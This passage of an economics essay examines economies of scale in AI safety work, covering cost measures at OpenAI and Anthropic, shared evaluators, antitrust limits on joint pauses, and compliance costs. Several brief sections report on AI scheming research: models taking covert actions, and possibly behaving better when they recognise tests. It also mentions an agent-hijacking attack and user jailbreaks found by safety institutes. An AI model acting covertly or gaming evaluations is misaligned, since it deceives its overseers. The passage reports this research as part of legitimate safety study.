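Another approach is to follow one developer as it grows. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, while its costs rose from $12.5 billion to $34 billion. If revenue is a proxy for output, the scale measure is 1.26. Factors that differ between companies, such as management or country, don't affect this comparison as long as they stay the same for OpenAI.

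But one company's result can change greatly with the period measured. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. Its operating loss fell from $2.1 billion to $0.7 billion, so its operating costs rose from about $3.3 billion to $17 billion. That gives a scale measure of 1.60. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, but operating costs rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. The measure is then only 0.76, which suggests large diseconomies of scale.

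Neither figure is a good estimate of Anthropic's economies of scale. Over the year, the company got much more revenue from each dollar of compute, partly because it had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand then caught up. In the third quarter it ran short of compute and bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme, which are unrelated to the cost of running models.

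Calculating costs from Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which was $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third, raises the scale measure from 0.76 to 0.88. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than the same capacity would have cost under long contracts, removing that premium raises the measure to about 1.2. Any premium above about 17% puts the measure above 1. This rough correction assumes that Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter. The company has said only that the premium was significant. Still, the apparent diseconomies could easily come from the timing of its contracts.

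Following one developer over time also mixes the effect of growth with the effects of other changes, such as better chips. Comparing developers' changes over the same period can remove some of those other effects. Suppose the average cost falls by 40% at a developer that quadruples its output and by 30% at one that stays the same size. If better technology helped both equally, growth explains only the remaining difference, a cost reduction of about 14%. That implies a scale measure of about 1.1. However, technology may not have helped both equally, because some algorithms work better in larger training runs.

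### Output that keeps improving

An AI developer's output is harder to count than a bank's. Economists can count a dollar of loans in much the same way from one year to the next, but a million tokens from this year's model may be worth far more to a customer than a million from last year's.

Revenue partly reflects quality, but it also changes with prices. In September 2026, Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model had cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. If customers responded by completing 60% more tasks, revenue would fall by about 4%. An economist who measured output by revenue would record a decline even though the models had done far more work.

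The number of tasks would be a better measure if developers published it, but tasks also vary in difficulty. A practical alternative is to compare what developers spend to reach the same capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from around 40 benchmarks to put about 200 models on one scale. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A benchmark is informative only for models whose capability is near its difficulty, because much weaker models get almost nothing right and much stronger ones get almost everything right. By linking easy and hard benchmarks, Ho and colleagues could compare models that had never taken the same test.

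The comparison also has to allow for progress over time. Suppose a large developer spends $120 million training a model, and a year later a small one spends $40 million to reach the same score. The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so by then the large developer could have trained an equally capable model for about $20 million, half what the small one spent. Comparing the original costs without this adjustment would make the small developer appear three times as efficient.

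This correction works better for training costs than for the cost of serving customers. The sixfold figure is an average for leading models, and a small developer might have copied some of its methods from the large one. Ho and colleagues warn that a single score oversimplifies what models can do, and that a developer can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better overall. Economists should therefore repeat the comparison with several measures of capability and see whether the larger developer still has lower costs.

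### Compute prices between partners

A developer's recorded costs may also depend on prices that its business partners set for their own reasons. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs. Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reported that Microsoft also held roughly 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft could charge OpenAI a low price for compute and profit from its shares instead, or recover some of its investment by charging a high price.

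Anthropic has similar ties. Amazon and Google have invested in the company, and both sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the suppliers that bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's stock market listing.

Hughes and Mester avoided a similar problem by using the consolidated accounts of each banking group, which leave out whatever one part of the group charges another. OpenAI and Microsoft are separate companies, so economists have no consolidated accounts covering both. They could instead use the rents that unrelated companies pay for similar chips, but Anthropic's filing gives the total value of its contracts, not the computing power each one provides.

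Without a reliable price, economists can calculate a range. OpenAI's true costs in 2025 were $37.4 billion if unrelated customers would have paid 20% more than Microsoft charged it that year, and $30.6 billion if they would have paid 20% less. If the 2024 prices were accurate, OpenAI's scale measure falls from 1.26 to 1.15 in the first case and rises to 1.41 in the second, staying above 1 in both. If Microsoft gave the same discount in both years and accounted for the same share of OpenAI's costs, the discount would not affect the measure, which is another reason to study changes within one company.

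### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, so part of the $10 million of missing safety work in the example might really be a cost of making a better product.

The possible error is small. The full $10 million would be a cost of safety if the work had no commercial value, and none of it would be if the work brought in more than $10 million from customers, since the developer would then have a commercial reason to do it anyway. The net cost should therefore be between zero and $10 million, which puts the large developer's saving between 23% and 25%. A developer could narrow the range by offering some customers the model without the extra training, where this was safe, and seeing whether they would pay less for it.

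A developer's managers may also value safety for its own sake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others its conduct affects. Such a company's extra spending on safety would count as waste in a standard cost function, so Hughes and Mester's model, which allows for managers' attitude to risk, would suit the company better.

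### No record of catastrophes

Past experience is very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for five years without one, for a total of 25 developer-years. Even if the chance had been 11% a year at each developer, they would have had about a 5% chance of getting through that period without a catastrophe. Ruling out an annual chance above 0.1% per developer with 95% confidence would take almost 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or about 600 years for five developers. By then the models would have changed completely, so the early years would be poor evidence about the later ones.

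Near misses are more common and can help, but only if someone can estimate how often a near miss would turn into a catastrophe. Evaluators could at least give their ratings as probability ranges, which would let economists calculate the large developer's costs at both ends of each range.

Suppose evaluators put the chance of an accident at either invented developer between 0.01% and 1% a year, and the large developer's uninsured loss between $5 billion and $50 billion. The large developer's units then cost anywhere from 27% less than the small one's, if both numbers are at the low end, to 65% more, if both are at the high end, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the large developer has any advantage. Better financial accounts would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the probability and size of the loss.

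## Getting economies of scale in safety without larger developers

Developers can get some of the economies of scale in safety work without growing, by sharing its cost. Once researchers have published a test or a training method, any developer can use it for little more than the cost of running it, and one company's use doesn't leave less for the others.

In the earlier example, a developer handling 100 trillion tokens a year paid 60 cents per million tokens for safety work, and one ten times as large paid 15 cents. If five developers split the fixed cost of $50 million equally, the smaller developer would pay 20 cents, close to what the larger one paid alone.

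But developers can't share all of this work, because each still has to test its own models, protect its own weights and make sure its filters are on. If that work costs $30 million of the $50 million, sharing the other $20 million lowers the small developer's cost only to 44 cents. Trade secrets can reduce the saving further, because a company may refuse to publish a safety method that reveals how it trains its models.

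### Joint research and shared information

Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead.

Developers have already done some work of this kind. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's models that summer and published the results. Each company got its models checked with tests its own staff had not designed. But the exercise covered only publicly released models, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack a year later was internal.

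One test can also serve several developers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, built situations in which a model might secretly withhold or distort information that mattered to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then trained two of its models to reason about a rule against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

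Other developers could add to their safety capacity by copying that training without repeating the research. But some serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. If every developer adopted a method that mainly taught models to behave well when tested, all of them would be falsely reassured at once.

### The antitrust dispute

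In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to jointly slow the development of frontier models. He wrote that the American government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

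On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, according to The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They have no leaked documents and rely on executives' public statements and press reports. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

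American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but treat some, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this second group. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

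Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if the companies sign an agreement to do so. Separate contracts with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses are less risky than such an agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

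Most joint safety research carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably treat these very differently, though existing legal protection for joint research is only partial. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests building on a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could similarly share information about flaws, incidents and defences without discussing release dates or spending on training.

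Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from competition. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

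Guidance would help with joint research, but it wouldn't have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit, because it only tells companies what the agencies plan to enforce, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Such a law would also apply to developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

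### Evaluators that serve several developers

An outside evaluator can develop tests once and use them at many companies. In a single exercise in early 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A small developer could use such an evaluator instead of hiring a comparable team.

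Evaluators can find more if they work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six people had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has much less access and needs approval to publish.

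OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

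In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

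When an evaluator serves several companies, each company also has a reason to withhold information from it. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These barriers protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for an evaluator to use what it learns at one developer to find faults at another, which is one of the main advantages of sharing an evaluator.

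Evaluators' funding is another problem. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic thinks governments or a common fund should eventually pay for evaluations.

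A shared evaluator can also concentrate risk. Suppose five developers' models all have the same dangerous flaw. Their shared evaluator spends $20 million a year developing tests and $5 million applying them at each developer. It has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, and if it misses the flaw in one model, it misses it in all five.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Chance of missing the flaw at a given developer | Chance of missing it at all five |
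|---|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluator for each developer | $125 million | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One evaluator for all five | $45 million | 10% | 10% |
| Two evaluators, each covering all five | $90 million | 1% | 1% |

Two shared evaluators cost less than five separate ones and give each developer much better protection. Five separate evaluators are less likely to all miss a flaw common to all the developers, but when one of them finds it, the other developers benefit only if that evaluator can tell them.

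These figures assume that evaluators make independent mistakes. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a weakness they all share, such as relying on the same AI model to read transcripts, two evaluators would both miss the flaw 5.3% of the time. Having all five check every developer would lower the miss rate only to 5.0%. Developers therefore gain more from a second evaluator with different methods than from several similar ones.

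### Public institutes and public compute

Governments can pay for testing that no single developer would fund, and publish methods that everyone can use. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, and found that users could get past its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

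The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute's experts at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Finding it took specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and a public institute can make such a team available to every developer.

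These institutes have tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) questioned how effective such agreements would be, since a developer can refuse access when it has most to hide. A government may also be lenient with its own companies if it wants them to beat foreign rivals. If one institute approved every model, it would concentrate risk just as a single private evaluator would, so two countries' institutes should keep some of their tests separate even when they work together.

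Public compute would let outside researchers do safety research themselves. A $100 million fund would buy about 4.5 million hours of AI agents' work on safety at $22 an hour, which is what Anthropic's automated researchers cost. The same fund could not pay for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $140 million by the earlier estimate. Outside researchers could study open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

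A fund like this would add a lot of safety capacity without creating another frontier developer, as long as its rules barred researchers from training frontier models. It would help less with problems that appear only inside a developer's own systems, such as when a promising method fails on a production model.

### A single joint project

Companies or governments would share costs most completely by combining frontier development in one project. No such project exists for frontier AI, but CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a partial precedent, since its member countries share particle accelerators that few could afford alone.

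Suppose five developers each spend $1 billion training similar models. A joint project could train one model for $1 billion and have $4 billion left. The five developers would also not be racing each other, a change that greatly reduced the danger in Gan's model.

But the managers might spend the $4 billion on a more capable model instead of on safety. Competition from abroad could still push them to do so. The project would also concentrate risk more than any of the other arrangements, because everyone would depend on the same model, the same security and the same few decision-makers. It would in effect create one very large developer, with the concentration of power that worried Hadshar and Davidson.

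A joint project limited to safety would avoid much of this danger. Developers would keep training their own models but pay for a common laboratory to produce tests, security tools and alignment methods. They would get most of the savings from work that transfers between companies. The project could also fund several competing methods so that developers did not all depend on the same idea. Each developer would still have to apply the methods to its own models, and outsiders would still need to check that it had done so.

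### Compliance costs and the size of developers

Safety rules can make size more of an advantage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and a regulator or another independent reviewer looks for weaknesses. This lets developers use new methods without waiting for regulators to update detailed rules.

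In one illustration, a developer must argue that its system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No record of safe operation could be long enough to prove this, so the developer would have to show that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event or that its safeguards work. Reviewers would need time and expertise to judge the argument.

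Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit an industry with a few well-resourced developers, because regulators can review each case more thoroughly and the companies can bear the cost. For example, a regulator with 100 reviewers can assign 20 to each of five developers, but only two to each of fifty. This advantage of concentration depends on the regulator being able to stand up to very large companies.

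The same costs can protect those companies from competition. If complying with the rules cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in annual sales. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would therefore help established companies at the expense of new ones. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar objection to the White House Accord. The companies that signed it already had most of the safety teams and procedures it describes, so if Congress made it law, other developers would face most of the new cost.

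In a post archived by The Code, a defender of Anthropic's approach replied that the company tries to support rules that slow down the largest developers and leave smaller ones free to catch up. California's law partly fits this description, because it requires only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. But a $20 million cost would still take 4% of the revenue of a developer just above that line, which gives it a reason to stay below. An exempt developer could also build a dangerous model, so an exemption based on revenue makes more sense for paperwork than for tests of dangerous capabilities.

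Sharing the cost could reduce this conflict between safety and competition. Buhl and colleagues suggest templates and common standards to make safety cases cheaper to write. Governments could also fund evaluators with a levy on developers' revenue. With a 0.1% levy, Anthropic would pay about $68 million a year, three-quarters of the cost of the two shared evaluators in the table, while a developer with $500 million of revenue would pay $500,000. A public body should collect the money and choose the evaluators, because a company that paid evaluators most of their fees directly could threaten to hire others.
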